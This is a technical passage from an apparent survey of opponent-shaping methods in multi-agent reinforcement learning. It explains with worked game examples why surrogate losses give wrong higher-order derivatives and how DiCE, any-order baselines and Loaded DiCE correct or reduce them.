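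In the two-round prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the opponent first cooperates with probability $q$, and if it does, the shaping agent responds by cooperating with probability $a$. If the opponent cooperates and the shaping agent then defects, the opponent's return is −2.92 and its gradient estimate is $-2.92/q$, or −5.84 at $q=1/2$. This expression does not contain $a$, so its derivative with respect to $a$ is zero. The same is true for every other possible sequence of moves, so the average is zero however large the batch, while the true value is 1.92.

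An agent that relies on this code does not shape its opponent. It is a naive learner under the published Taylor rule and becomes LookAhead under the direct rule. LookAhead agents mostly defected in Letcher and colleagues' tests on the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### The surrogate loss

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, gave a general recipe for code of this kind. They describe a computation as a graph whose nodes are inputs (such as policy parameters), ordinary functions, or random draws (such as actions). Some of the nodes are costs, and the objective is their expected sum. For a learning agent, rewards take the place of costs. The surrogate loss is then

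$$L=\sum_w \log p(w;\theta)\,\hat Q_w+\sum_c c ,$$

where $w$ runs over the random draws and $\hat Q_w$ is the sum of the costs that $w$ influences, frozen at its sampled value. Differentiating $L$ once gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The second sum contributes only if a cost contains the parameters directly.

The freezing is deliberate. If $\hat Q_w$ could vary, the product rule would add $\log p$ times the derivative of $Q_w$, which does not belong in the gradient. But it causes trouble at the next derivative. Take a single draw $x$ with cost $f(x;\theta)$, write $s$ for the score, and use primes for derivatives with respect to $\theta$. The true second derivative of the expected cost is

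$$\mathbb{E}\left[f s^2+f s'+2f's+f''\right].$$

Differentiating the surrogate loss twice gives only $f s'+f''$. The missing term, $f s^2$, matters even when $f$ does not depend on $\theta$. The earlier example of a single decision against a defector has rewards of −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, with $p=1/2$. The true second derivative of the expected reward is 0, but differentiating the surrogate loss twice gives an average of +0.625.

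Schulman and colleagues suggested a different way to get second derivatives, which is to apply the recipe again to the gradient estimate, since the estimate is itself a graph with random draws. The estimate $g=fs+f'$ becomes the new cost, and its surrogate loss is $\log p\cdot\hat g+g$. Differentiating this loss gives $\hat g s+g'$, which restores the $f s^2$ term.

*DiCE* shows that this still gives wrong estimates if the cost depends on the parameters. The first application treats $f$ as a constant in the product $fs$, so the library computes $g'$ as $fs'+f''$ instead of $fs'+f's+f''$. The second-order estimate therefore loses one of its two $f's$ terms.

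### A worked example

The paper's example has one random draw, which is 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The cost is $1-\theta$ if the draw is 1 and $1+\theta$ if it is 0. The objective is therefore

$$\theta(1-\theta)+(1-\theta)(1+\theta)=1+\theta-2\theta^2,$$

with first derivative $1-4\theta$ and second derivative −4. The following table gives each quantity for both outcomes, and its average.

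| | Draw is 1 | Draw is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, $f$ | $1-\theta$ | $1+\theta$ | $1+\theta-2\theta^2$ |
| Score, $s$ | $1/\theta$ | $-1/(1-\theta)$ | 0 |
| Derivative of the cost, $f'$ | −1 | +1 | $1-2\theta$ |
| Gradient estimate, $fs+f'$ | $1/\theta-2$ | $-2\theta/(1-\theta)$ | $1-4\theta$ |
| Repeated surrogate loss, $\hat g s+fs'$ | $-1/\theta$ | $-1/(1-\theta)$ | −2 |
| Missing term, $f's$ | $-1/\theta$ | $-1/(1-\theta)$ | −2 |
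| Correct second-derivative estimate | $-2/\theta$ | $-2/(1-\theta)$ | −4 |

The gradient is correct, but the second derivative is half what it should be. This error can keep Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the second derivative to choose a step, from converging. At $\theta=0.5$ the gradient is −1. With the correct second derivative of −4, the method reaches the objective's maximum at 0.25 in one step. With −2, it moves to 0, where the gradient is +1, then back to 0.5, and keeps alternating between the two points unless the steps are shortened.

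Most games used to study opponent shaping do not have this problem at second order, because their rewards do not contain the policy parameters, so $f'$ is zero. The problem does arise in some standard algorithms, such as soft Q-learning, which adjusts the reward according to how random the policy is, to keep the agent exploring. That part of the reward depends directly on the parameters and also on which states the agent's earlier actions lead to. The error then varies with the parameters instead of being a constant factor of two.

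Repeating the recipe can give wrong derivatives from the third onwards, even with ordinary rewards. The gradient estimate always contains $\theta$ through the score, so the cost in the next round depends on the parameters. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability $\theta$ and receives a reward of 1 if it cooperates and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $\theta$, so the third derivative is 0, but the repeated surrogate loss gives $1/\theta^2$, which is 4 at $\theta=1/2$. Second-order LOLA uses third derivatives, so this error can affect it.

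### The DiCE operator

DiCE leaves the costs unfrozen and multiplies each one by an expression that keeps track of how it came to be sampled. For a set $W$ of random draws, the DiCE operator $\square(W)$, which the paper calls MagicBox, has two properties:

1. It evaluates to 1.
2. Its derivative is $\nabla_\theta\square(W)=\square(W)\sum_{w\in W}\nabla_\theta\log p(w;\theta)$.

An expression can equal 1 at the current parameters and still have a slope there. $\square(W)$ is the probability of the recorded draws under $\theta$, divided by their probability under the parameters that generated them. The ratio is 1 at present but would change if $\theta$ moved. The implementation is

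$$\square(W)=\exp\big(\tau-\bot(\tau)\big),\qquad \tau=\sum_{w\in W}\log p(w;\theta).$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for stop-gradient, a standard library function that returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The exponent $\tau - \bot(\tau)$ therefore evaluates to 0, and $\square(W)$ evaluates to 1. Only the first $\tau$ contributes to the derivative, which is $\square(W)\nabla_\theta\tau$, as property 2 requires. *DiCE* credits an earlier version of a TensorFlow library with the same trick.

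One could also compute the ratio of probabilities directly, but the exponential form is numerically safer. If two agents each make 150 moves, each with probability one half, the recorded game has a probability of $2^{-300}$, or about $5\times10^{-91}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. The sum of the logarithms is about −208, which single precision can represent.

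Schulman and colleagues had already listed a version of the surrogate loss that replaces the logarithm with a probability ratio. That version has a separate ratio for each draw, multiplied by frozen costs. DiCE instead multiplies together the ratios of all the draws that affect a given cost. Differentiating this product twice yields terms that combine the scores of two different draws. LOLA needs the terms in which one draw is agent 1's action and the other is agent 2's.

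The full objective is

$$L_\square=\sum_c \square(W_c)\,c ,$$

where $W_c$ contains every draw that depends on the parameters and influences the cost $c$. In the worked example there is one cost and one draw, so the objective is $\square(x)f$. Its second derivative evaluates to $fs^2+fs'+2f's+f''$. At $\theta=1/2$ the four terms are $2-2-4+0$ if the draw is 1 and $6-6-4+0$ if it is 0, so each outcome gives the correct answer of −4.

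### Why the derivatives are right at every order

The proof in *DiCE* works for one cost at a time. It starts from a list of quantities in which each is built from the one before:

$$c_0=c,\qquad c_{n+1}=\nabla_\theta c_n+c_n\sum_{w\in W}\nabla_\theta\log p(w;\theta).$$

The score-function argument, with an extra term because $c_n$ may contain $\theta$, shows that the average of $c_{n+1}$ is the derivative of the average of $c_n$. Applying this $n$ times shows that the average of $c_n$ is the $n$th derivative of the expected cost, so the list contains a correct estimator for every order. The remaining step is to show that automatic differentiation produces this list.

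Multiply each entry by the operator. Since $\square(W)$ evaluates to 1, the product $\square(W)c_n$ still evaluates to $c_n$. The product rule and property 2 give its derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\square(W)\,c_n\big)=\square(W)\,\nabla_\theta c_n+\square(W)\,c_n\sum_{w\in W}\nabla_\theta\log p(w;\theta)=\square(W)\,c_{n+1}.$$

Differentiating each product on the list once gives the next one. A library that differentiates $\square(W)c_0$ $n$ times therefore produces $\square(W)c_n$, whose average is the $n$th derivative. Summing over the costs completes the proof.

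$W$ stays the same throughout, as the argument requires, because $c_{n+1}$ contains no draws beyond those that already influenced $c_n$. The surrogate loss is harder to extend because it attaches later costs to each draw, instead of collecting the draws that influence each cost, and every differentiation creates new costs to attach.

The theorem is about averages and does not bound the variance. It also concerns derivatives of an expected return. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) later argued in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that these are the wrong derivatives when the learner's own step is computed from a finite sample.

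### The objective for two players

For a game between two agents, the DiCE objective for agent $i$ is

$$V^i_\square=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square\big(u^1_0,u^2_0,\dots,u^1_t,u^2_t\big)\,r^i_t .$$

The operator covers both agents' actions up to and including time $t$, because any of them may have affected the reward at time $t$. Differentiating agent 2's objective with respect to $\theta^2$ and then $\theta^1$ gives exactly the estimator of the mixed second derivative that Foerster and colleagues had derived by hand. In the two-round game, when the opponent cooperates and the shaping agent then defects, DiCE and the hand-derived formula both give 7.68 for the entry that ordinary code sets to zero. For this derivative, DiCE saves work and reduces the risk of mistakes, but its estimate from a given game is no less noisy than the formula's.

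The operator must include both agents' actions, even though the objective describes agent 2's learning. If it included only agent 2's, the gradient with respect to $\theta^2$ would still be correct on average, so testing first derivatives would not reveal the error, but the shaping term would again be zero. The operator must also include actions from earlier rounds. Otherwise it would miss the effect of the opponent's opening move on its reward in round two, and reciprocity depends on that effect. Like the hand-derived estimator, the operator leaves out later actions because they would only add noise.

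*ipd_DiCE_om.py*, a PyTorch program for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, defines the DiCE operator in one line and applies it to a running total of both players' log-probabilities.

### LOLA-DiCE, step by step

With an objective that remains correct under repeated differentiation, an agent no longer needs the Taylor expansion. It can simulate the opponent's learning and differentiate through the simulation. For agent 1, LOLA-DiCE works as follows:

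1. Copy the opponent's parameters $\theta^2$ into a temporary vector $\tilde\theta^2$.
2. Play a batch of games between agent 1 and an opponent with parameters $\tilde\theta^2$.
3. Build the opponent's DiCE objective from these games and take a look-ahead step, $\tilde\theta^2\leftarrow\tilde\theta^2+\eta\nabla_{\tilde\theta^2}V^2_\square$. Keep the record of operations, so that $\tilde\theta^2$ remains a function of $\theta^1$.
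4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the opponent has taken $K$ look-ahead steps.
5. Play a new batch against the resulting opponent, build agent 1's own DiCE objective, differentiate it with respect to $\theta^1$, and take a step.

Agent 1 then discards the simulated opponent. If the real opponent also uses LOLA-DiCE, it runs the same procedure with the roles reversed. *DiCE* notes that this procedure resembles MAML, which searches for initial parameters from which a few learning steps are enough for a new task. MAML also has an inner loop of learning steps and an outer loop that differentiates through them. Zhao and colleagues later built their POLA-DiCE method on the same two-loop structure.

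In step 5, $\theta^1$ affects the objective in two ways. For each game the gradient is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^1_t\left[\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(u^1_l|s_l)+\frac{d\tilde\theta^2}{d\theta^1}\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_{\tilde\theta^2}\log\pi^2(u^2_l|s_l)\right].$$

The scores for agent 1's own actions adjust its policy to the opponent it expects to meet, so they include the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped. The scores for the opponent's actions, which depend on $\theta^1$ through the look-ahead step, provide the shaping term. Agent 1's objective must therefore include the opponent's actions as well as its own, or step 3 would have no effect on the update.

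Using a new batch in step 5 also removes the bias from using the same games twice, because the opponent's response and its value to agent 1 come from separate batches. In the two-round game, the product of these two factors averages the correct 3.84 instead of −11.2, even with one game in each batch. The average is exactly correct here because agent 1's return is linear in $q$. In general, noise in the look-ahead step can still bias the update.

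The price, as for any direct version of LOLA that learns from play, is that agent 1 needs a simulator of the game.

### Several look-ahead steps

With one look-ahead step, the effect of $\theta^1$ on the opponent is just $\eta$ times the mixed second derivative. With more steps the effects accumulate. If $D_k$ is the derivative of the simulated opponent's parameters with respect to $\theta^1$ after $k$ steps, then $D_0=0$ and

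$$D_{k+1}=D_k\left(I+\eta\,\nabla^2_{\theta^2}V^2\right)+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 ,$$

with the derivatives taken at the parameters reached after $k$ steps. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the equivalent formula for a whole class of methods that differentiate through learning steps, and list LOLA as a one-step case.

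The bracket accounts for the change in the opponent's gradient caused by agent 1's earlier influence on the opponent's parameters. It contains the opponent's own Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\theta^2$ alone. Code that differentiates the surrogate loss twice would lose the squared score in this Hessian, so a dependable objective is more useful here than in the one-step case. No third derivatives appear, however large $K$ is, because the simulated opponent remains a naive learner at every step.

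In the two-round game, the opponent's return is linear in $q$, so its Hessian is zero and its gradient is the same at each step. $K$ steps at rate $\eta$ therefore have the same effect as one step at rate $K\eta$. The direct version of LOLA raises $a$, the reward for cooperation, only if $K\eta$ exceeds 0.1. At a rate of 0.05, the gradient for $a$ is −0.24 with one look-ahead step, zero with two and +0.24 with three.

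In games with curvature, adding look-ahead steps is no longer identical to raising the rate, but both move the simulated opponent further. An experiment that adds steps at a fixed rate is therefore hard to interpret. Willi and colleagues found that LOLA ended in mutual defection at low rates even with exact derivatives, so any benefit from additional steps might come largely from moving the opponent further. Testing for a separate benefit would require comparing $K$ steps at rate $\eta$ with one step at rate $K\eta$.

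### Checking the derivatives

The experiments in *DiCE* all use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because its return can be computed exactly and used to check the estimates. With fixed policies and 100,000 samples, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 0.999 for the gradients and 0.97 for the Hessians.

A correlation shows whether the large and small entries are in the right places, but it would not reveal that every entry was half its proper size, which is the surrogate loss's error in the worked example. *DiCE* also plots the estimated entries together with the exact ones, where such an error would be visible, and reports that they match. Together with the proof, this is good evidence that the operator and its implementation are correct.

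If all of the remaining error is sampling noise, a correlation of 0.999 for the gradient means that the noise variance is about 0.2% of the variance among the true entries. The Hessian's correlation of 0.97 means about 6%, roughly thirty times as much. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of games. If each sample is one game, cutting 100,000 games to 64 would make the Hessian's noise variance about a hundred times the variance among its true entries, and its correlation would fall to about 0.1. The gradient's would fall to about 0.5. These are rough extrapolations for the same policies and baseline, but they suggest that an agent learning from batches of 64 gets very little reliable information about second derivatives from any one update and has to rely on errors cancelling over many updates.

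DiCE can include a baseline by adding a term for each action:

$$\sum_{w}\big(1-\square(\{w\})\big)\,b_w .$$

Every bracket evaluates to zero, so the value of the objective does not change. Differentiating once subtracts $b_w$ times the score, as with an ordinary baseline. In tests with 128 samples, the gradient estimates improved as the learned baseline became more accurate, and *DiCE* calls the baseline a key component for accurate gradients. The baseline improves estimates of second derivatives much less, and *Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) aims to fix this.

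### The training comparison

*DiCE* then compares naive learning, the original sampled LOLA, and LOLA-DiCE with different numbers of look-ahead steps. Each game lasted 150 rounds, which is close to endless because, at a discount factor of 0.96, later rounds would carry only 0.2% of the total weight. The batch size was 64, the look-ahead rate 1 and the learning rate 0.3, with five training runs per method. At this batch size, the original LOLA did not learn stably. LOLA-DiCE agents reached high joint returns, comparable to those for which the original had needed batches of about 4,000.

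The batch size fell by a factor of 62, but the saving in games is smaller. An agent with $K$ look-ahead steps plays $K+1$ batches for each update. That is 128 games with one step and 256 with three, or between a thirty-first and a sixteenth of 4,000. This is still a large saving, and it needs an explanation, because the estimate of the mixed derivative from a given game is the same in both methods. They differ in several other respects:

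| | Original sampled LOLA | LOLA-DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Return that the agent improves | Taylor expansion around the current parameters | Return after the look-ahead steps |
| Term that Foerster and colleagues dropped | Left out | Included |
| Games for the two factors of the shaping term | Apparently the same batch | Separate batches |
| Look-ahead steps | One | Any number |
| Learning rate in the published experiments | 0.005 | 0.3 |

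Separate batches are a plausible cause. The bias from using the same games twice is inversely proportional to the batch size, so it would be about 62 times larger at 64 games than at 4,000. The step sizes may also matter. *DiCE* gives only one pair and does not say whether the original rule had settings suited to small batches. It also does not change one feature at a time, so the result supports LOLA-DiCE as a whole but does not show which part was responsible, or that the DiCE operator made the second derivatives less noisy.

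Five runs also leave the success rate uncertain. A method that reaches cooperation only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so in all five runs. The comparison measures average joint return, which does not distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, which is easily exploited. The original LOLA experiments had reported the policies themselves.

### What small tabular policies leave open

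Each policy in this game is a short table with one parameter per state, and a batch of 64 games provides 9,600 rounds for estimating the 25 entries of the mixed second derivative. In a neural network, a single weight can affect the agent's behaviour in every state, and the mixed second derivative has far more entries. The theorem holds for networks too, but it does not establish how many games they would need. *DiCE* includes no experiment on the Coin Game or any other task with neural-network policies, where there would be no exact Hessian for comparison.

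A table also makes it easy to learn the opponent's parameters by watching it play. *ipd_DiCE_om.py* counts how often the opponent cooperates in each of the five states and converts the frequencies into parameters. Each batch provides 19,200 moves, so the estimates are accurate for states that come up often. A state that never occurs gets a default probability of one half. A network's weights can't be recovered this way, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. When Foerster and colleagues made LOLA agents infer each other's networks in the Coin Game, the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's colour fell from about 80% to about 60%, which lowered the joint score per coin from 0.6 to 0.2.

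## 2018 to 2019: reducing the variance of second-order estimates

DiCE's estimates of second derivatives are correct on average, but the estimate from any one game can be far off. Part of this noise comes simply from the overall size of the payoffs, and one round of matching pennies is enough to measure that part.

Player 1 wins a point if the two coins match, and player 2 wins a point if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of choosing heads, each computed from a parameter as $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let both equal one half. Now add 10 to every payoff, so that player 2 receives 9 when the coins match and 11 when they differ. The addition gives neither player a reason to play differently. Player 2's expected return and its mixed derivative are

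$$V^2=10-(2p-1)(2q-1),\qquad \frac{\partial^2V^2}{\partial\theta^1\partial\theta^2}=-4\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)=-0.25 .$$

To estimate this derivative from play, an agent multiplies player 2's reward by both players' scores. Each score is +1/2 after heads and −1/2 after tails.

| | Coins match | Coins differ | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two scores | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
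| Estimate from the raw reward | +2.25 | −2.75 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| Estimate after subtracting 10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

A single raw estimate is typically off by 2.5, ten times the true value of 0.25. The agent needs $(2.5/0.025)^2=10{,}000$ rounds to reduce the standard error to 0.025, a tenth of the true value. If it first subtracts a baseline of 10 from the reward, one round gives the exact answer.

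The constant 10 minimizes the variance here. Schulman and colleagues give the variance-minimizing constant for a first derivative as the average reward weighted by the squared score. For a mixed derivative, the weight is the squared product of the two scores. In matching pennies, this formula gives player 2's average reward, whatever the two policies are.

The cancellation is perfect only when both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. If both choose heads 90% of the time, the true derivative shrinks to −0.032, and an agent needs about 68,000 rounds for the same relative accuracy without a baseline, or about 360 with the best constant baseline. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a similar pattern in first derivatives for a single agent without a baseline. The ratio of the estimate's variance to the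 squared length of the true gradient typically rose as the policy approached an optimum and became less random. In matching pennies without a baseline, the corresponding ratio for the mixed derivative rises from 100 to 680 as the players go from 50% to 90% heads. A batch size that works at the start of training may therefore be too small later.

### Why the original DiCE baseline does not help

The baseline in *DiCE* adds $(1-\square(\{w\}))\,b_w$ to the objective for each action $w$. The operator $\square$ covers only that action, so the bracket depends on only one player's parameters. In matching pennies, the term for player 1's action contains only $\theta^1$ and the term for player 2's contains only $\theta^2$, so differentiating either term with respect to both parameters gives zero. The agent's estimates of the mixed derivative therefore remain 2.25 and −2.75 whatever the value of $b_w$.

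In a longer game it helps to sort the mixed derivative by pairs of moves. Let $s^1_l$ be agent 1's score in round $l$, $s^2_k$ the opponent's score in round $k$, and $R^2_m$ the opponent's discounted return from round $m$ onwards. The estimator that DiCE produces is then

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{k}\gamma^{m}R^2_{m}\;s^1_l\,(s^2_k)^{\top},\qquad m=\max(l,k).$$

The term for each pair of moves multiplies the rewards that follow the later move, because earlier rewards cannot depend on both moves. A game of 150 rounds has 22,500 such pairs. If every reward contains a constant part, so does every $R^2_m$, and the original baseline does not remove it from any of them.

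If a programmer treats the two players' simultaneous moves as one draw and applies the operator to both, the original baseline covers the 150 pairs in which both moves come from the same round. It still misses the pairs from different rounds, and reciprocity depends on those because a reply always comes after the move it answers.

### A baseline for every order

Mao, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Any Order Gradient Estimation in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, pointed out that DiCE's baseline applies only to first derivatives, and they added a further term to repair it. The combined baseline is

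$$\sum_w\big(1-\square(\{w\})\big)\,\square(S_w)\,b_w ,$$

where $S_w$ contains the earlier draws that influenced $w$. The extra factor $\square(S_w)$ evaluates to 1, so it changes neither the value of the objective nor its first derivative. Its effect begins at the second derivative. Differentiating the bracket with respect to one agent's parameters and the extra factor with respect to the other's gives $-b_w$ times the score of $w$ times the sum of the earlier scores. This is exactly the correction that the pairs from different rounds were missing. The agent needs no new network for it, since $b_w$ can be the same prediction of future reward that it already uses for first derivatives.

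The correction does not bias the estimate. Given the earlier draws, the probabilities of the possible values of $w$ sum to 1 for any parameters, so every derivative of that sum is zero. The bracket's derivatives therefore average to zero at every order, provided that $b_w$ does not depend on $w$. Mao and colleagues report that the new term greatly reduces the variance of second-derivative estimates, and their experiments show a reduction for third and fourth derivatives too. They also applied the second-order version to LOLA-DiCE.

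Simultaneous moves are an awkward case. Neither player's coin influences the other's in matching pennies, so $S_w$ is empty for both, the extra factor is just 1, and the mixed derivative is again left without a baseline. *Storchastic* (2021), a general framework for differentiating through random draws, uses a slightly different version that avoids the problem. It puts the draws in a fixed order and lets $S_w$ contain every draw that comes before $w$, whether or not it had any influence. With the same constant $b$ for both coins, the two baseline terms then add up to

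$$\big(1-\square(u^1)\big)b+\square(u^1)\big(1-\square(u^2)\big)b=b-\square(u^1,u^2)\,b .$$

Adding this to the objective $\square(u^1,u^2)\,r^2$ gives $\square(u^1,u^2)(r^2-b)+b$, which subtracts $b$ from the reward in the only term that affects the derivatives. At $b=10$, both outcomes give −0.25. Treating the two coins as a single draw has the same effect.

In *Taming MAML*, Liu, Socher and Xiong (2019) proposed a similar solution for the meta-learning method MAML. Their objective equals the expected reward when evaluated, and automatic differentiation adds the variance-reducing terms to its derivatives, using a separate baseline for each task. Farquhar and colleagues describe the two proposals as the same partial solution, found independently, and note that neither included a proof beyond the second order. *Storchastic* later provided a proof for all orders. This proof isn't necessary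 for ordinary LOLA because its shaping term uses only second derivatives.

### Dropping the pairs from different rounds

A baseline reduces the noise in each pair of moves but leaves the number of pairs as it was. An alternative is to leave most of the pairs out. Rothfuss and colleagues did this in 2018 with an estimator for meta-learning called LVC, for low-variance curvature. Farquhar and colleagues write its objective as

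$$J_{\mathrm{LVC}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\square(a_t)\,R_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $R_t$ the return from then on. The operator covers only the current action, whereas DiCE's covers the current action and all earlier ones.

The difference does not affect the first derivative. Differentiating once gives each action's score times the return that follows it, which is the ordinary policy gradient. The second derivative should also contain products of scores from different times, because an early action changes which states the agent reaches and therefore what its later choices are worth. LVC omits these products, so the estimator is biased from the second order on. This bias does not shrink with more data and remains even with an exact value for every return.

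The argument for omitting these products comes from single-agent learning. Farquhar and colleagues cite Furmston and colleagues, who observed that the omitted terms have high variance and become small when the policy is near a local optimum. If the terms contribute mostly noise, an agent may learn faster without them.

That argument fails for LOLA. With two agents, the LVC objective would apply the operator to both moves in round $t$, and the mixed derivative would keep only the pairs with $l=k$. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's choice in round one (probability $q$) and the shaping agent's reply in round two (probability $a$) never fall in the same round, so LVC estimates their mixed derivative as zero. The true value is $2\gamma = 1.92$ for every $q$, so it does not become small when the opponent reaches its optimum. In meta-learning, an agent differentiates its own return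 with respect to the parameters it has been improving. In LOLA, agent 1 differentiates the opponent's return with respect to agent 1's parameters, and that derivative need not vanish when the opponent plays well.

The loss is also complete in the iterated prisoner's dilemma if both players start with a 50% chance of cooperating in every state. Same-round pairs average to zero for the immediate reward because the opponent gains 1 by defecting, whatever agent 1 does. They average to zero for later rewards because two players who choose at random in every state have the same expected future rewards after every outcome. Every entry of LVC's estimate of the mixed derivative is therefore zero on average, so the LOLA agent gets no shaping term to start learning reciprocity from. Ordinary code accidentally gives the same result, but without the sampling noise that LVC adds.

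### From rewards to advantages

Farquhar and colleagues wanted an objective that keeps all the pairs and can also use a learned prediction in place of sampled rewards. Their method, Loaded DiCE, starts from the DiCE objective

$$J_\square=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square(a_{\le t})\,r_t ,$$

where $a_{\le t}$ stands for all actions up to and including time $t$. This objective attaches past actions to each single reward. Predictions of future reward do not fit into it, because they concern everything that comes after an action.

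The derivation therefore regroups the rewards. The return from time $t$ is $R_t=r_t+\gamma R_{t+1}$, so each reward is the difference $R_t-\gamma R_{t+1}$. Substituting this gives two sums:

$$J_\square=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square(a_{\le t})\,R_t-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t+1}\,\square(a_{\le t})\,R_{t+1}.$$

Shifting the index of the second sum by one turns $\square(a_{\le t})R_{t+1}$ into $\square(a_{<t})R_t$, where $a_{<t}$ leaves out the action at time $t$. Apart from the first return, the two sums now line up:

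$$J_\square=R_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big(\square(a_{\le t})-\square(a_{<t})\big)R_t .$$

The standalone term $R_0$ is a recorded number with no derivative, so an agent that needs only derivatives can omit it. Nothing else has changed, and the proof for DiCE still applies. The bracket equals $\square(a_{<t})(\square(a_t)-1)$, which is the any-order baseline's coefficient with the opposite sign. Subtracting a baseline from $R_t$ is therefore the same as adding the any-order baseline to the objective.

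The next step replaces the sampled return. Suppose that the current state and action contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The return then depends on earlier actions only through $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent can replace $R_t$ with its expected value $Q(s_t,a_t)$ without changing the average of any derivative. *DiCE* and the any-order baseline have no such option, because both use the rewards that the agent actually received. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) calls a function that can stand in for the sampled cost in this way a critic, and defines the advantage as the critic minus the baseline. With the state's average value $V(s_t)$ as the baseline, the objective becomes

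$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big(\square(a_{\le t})-\square(a_{<t})\big)A(s_t,a_t),\qquad A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t).$$

For two agents, $a_t$ must stand for both moves in round $t$, and the advantage must depend on both. A critic that predicts player 2's reward from player 2's move alone can give the wrong mixed derivative, although it would be a natural choice for a naive learner. In matching pennies, when both players choose heads with 50% probability, player 2's expected reward is 10 for either move, so this advantage is always zero and so is the estimated mixed derivative. The estimate of player 2's own gradient would still be correct, so a test of first derivatives would not catch the mistake.

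In the two-round game, an exact value function reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 3.3 to 1.92 and leaves the average at 1.92, so the agent needs only a third as many games for the same precision. If the opponent cooperates in round one, its expected reward in round two is −1 and its actual reward is 0 or −2, so the advantage of that round is +1 or −1. Multiplying the advantage by the scores and the discount gives an estimate of 3.84 whichever way the shaping agent replies. If the opponent defects in round one, the estimate is 0. The remaining noise comes from whether the opponent cooperates in round one, and no prediction of later rewards can remove it.

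The gain grows with the length of the game. With independent scores of variance 1, as assumed earlier, a reward at step $t$ multiplies a coefficient whose variance is $t^2$. In the regrouped objective, the advantage at step $t$ multiplies only the pairs whose later move is at step $t$, and their variance is

$$t^2-(t-1)^2=2t-1 .$$

At step 100 this is 199 instead of 10,000. If the advantages also have variance 1 and are independent of the scores and of one another, the variance of the whole estimate over $T$ undiscounted steps is $T^2$, compared with about $T^4/6$ for constant rewards of 1 and no baseline. Over 100 steps, these variances are 10,000 and about 17 million.

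### Generalized advantage estimation

An agent rarely has exact values. It has a learned approximation $\hat V$ and a record of actual rewards, and it can mix the two in different proportions. Loaded DiCE uses a standard method for this, generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}(\gamma\tau)^{t'-t}\big(r_{t'}+\gamma\hat V(s_{t'+1})-\hat V(s_{t'})\big).$$

Each bracket compares what happened in one step with what $\hat V$ had predicted. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how many later steps count. (Most reinforcement-learning texts call it $\lambda$, a letter that Loaded DiCE uses for something else.)

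At $\tau=1$ the predictions for all later states cancel, which leaves the sampled return minus $\hat V(s_t)$. The approximation is then only a baseline, so its errors cause no bias, but the estimate contains the noise of every later reward. At $\tau=0$ only the first bracket remains. The agent uses one actual reward and relies on $\hat V$ to estimate the rewards after it, so the noise is low but any error in $\hat V$ can bias the derivative.

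Suppose that in the two-round game $\hat V$ is correct except that it values the state after the opponent's cooperation at −1.5 instead of −1. The opponent's estimated gradient for $q$ then averages −1.48 at $\tau=0$, while the true gradient is −1. At $\tau=1$ the average equals the true gradient. The mixed derivative for $a$ and $q$ is unbiased at both settings because the advantage it uses comes from the last round, after which there are no rewards left to predict. In longer games the mixed derivative can also be biased.

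### Discounting past dependencies

Advantages reduce the noise that comes from future rewards. The coefficient still contains the scores of every earlier move, and Loaded DiCE reduces their influence with a second number, $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1:

$$J_\lambda=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(\prod_{t'\le t}\square(a_{t'})^{\lambda^{t-t'}}-\prod_{t'<t}\square(a_{t'})^{\lambda^{t-t'}}\Big)\hat A_t .$$

An action $d$ steps in the past has the exponent $\lambda^d$, so its score counts $\lambda^d$ times as much. A program can compute the objective in one pass through a recorded game:

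1. Set the objective $J$ and a running total $w$ to zero.
2. In each round, multiply $w$ by $\lambda$, store the result as $v$, and then add the log-probabilities of the round's moves to $w$. With two agents, this means both players' moves.
3. Compute $\exp(w-\bot(w))-\exp(v-\bot(v))$, where $\bot$ is the stop-gradient function. The difference evaluates to zero but has the required derivatives.
4. Multiply it by the round's advantage $\hat A_t$ and add the product to $J$.

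Farquhar and colleagues leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ at this stage, as is common in practice. This omission can matter for a shaping agent in long games. In the two-round game it changes the mixed derivative only slightly, from 1.92 to 2, but at $\gamma=0.96$ it would give the last of 150 rounds about 440 times its proper weight. The calculations below keep the factor.

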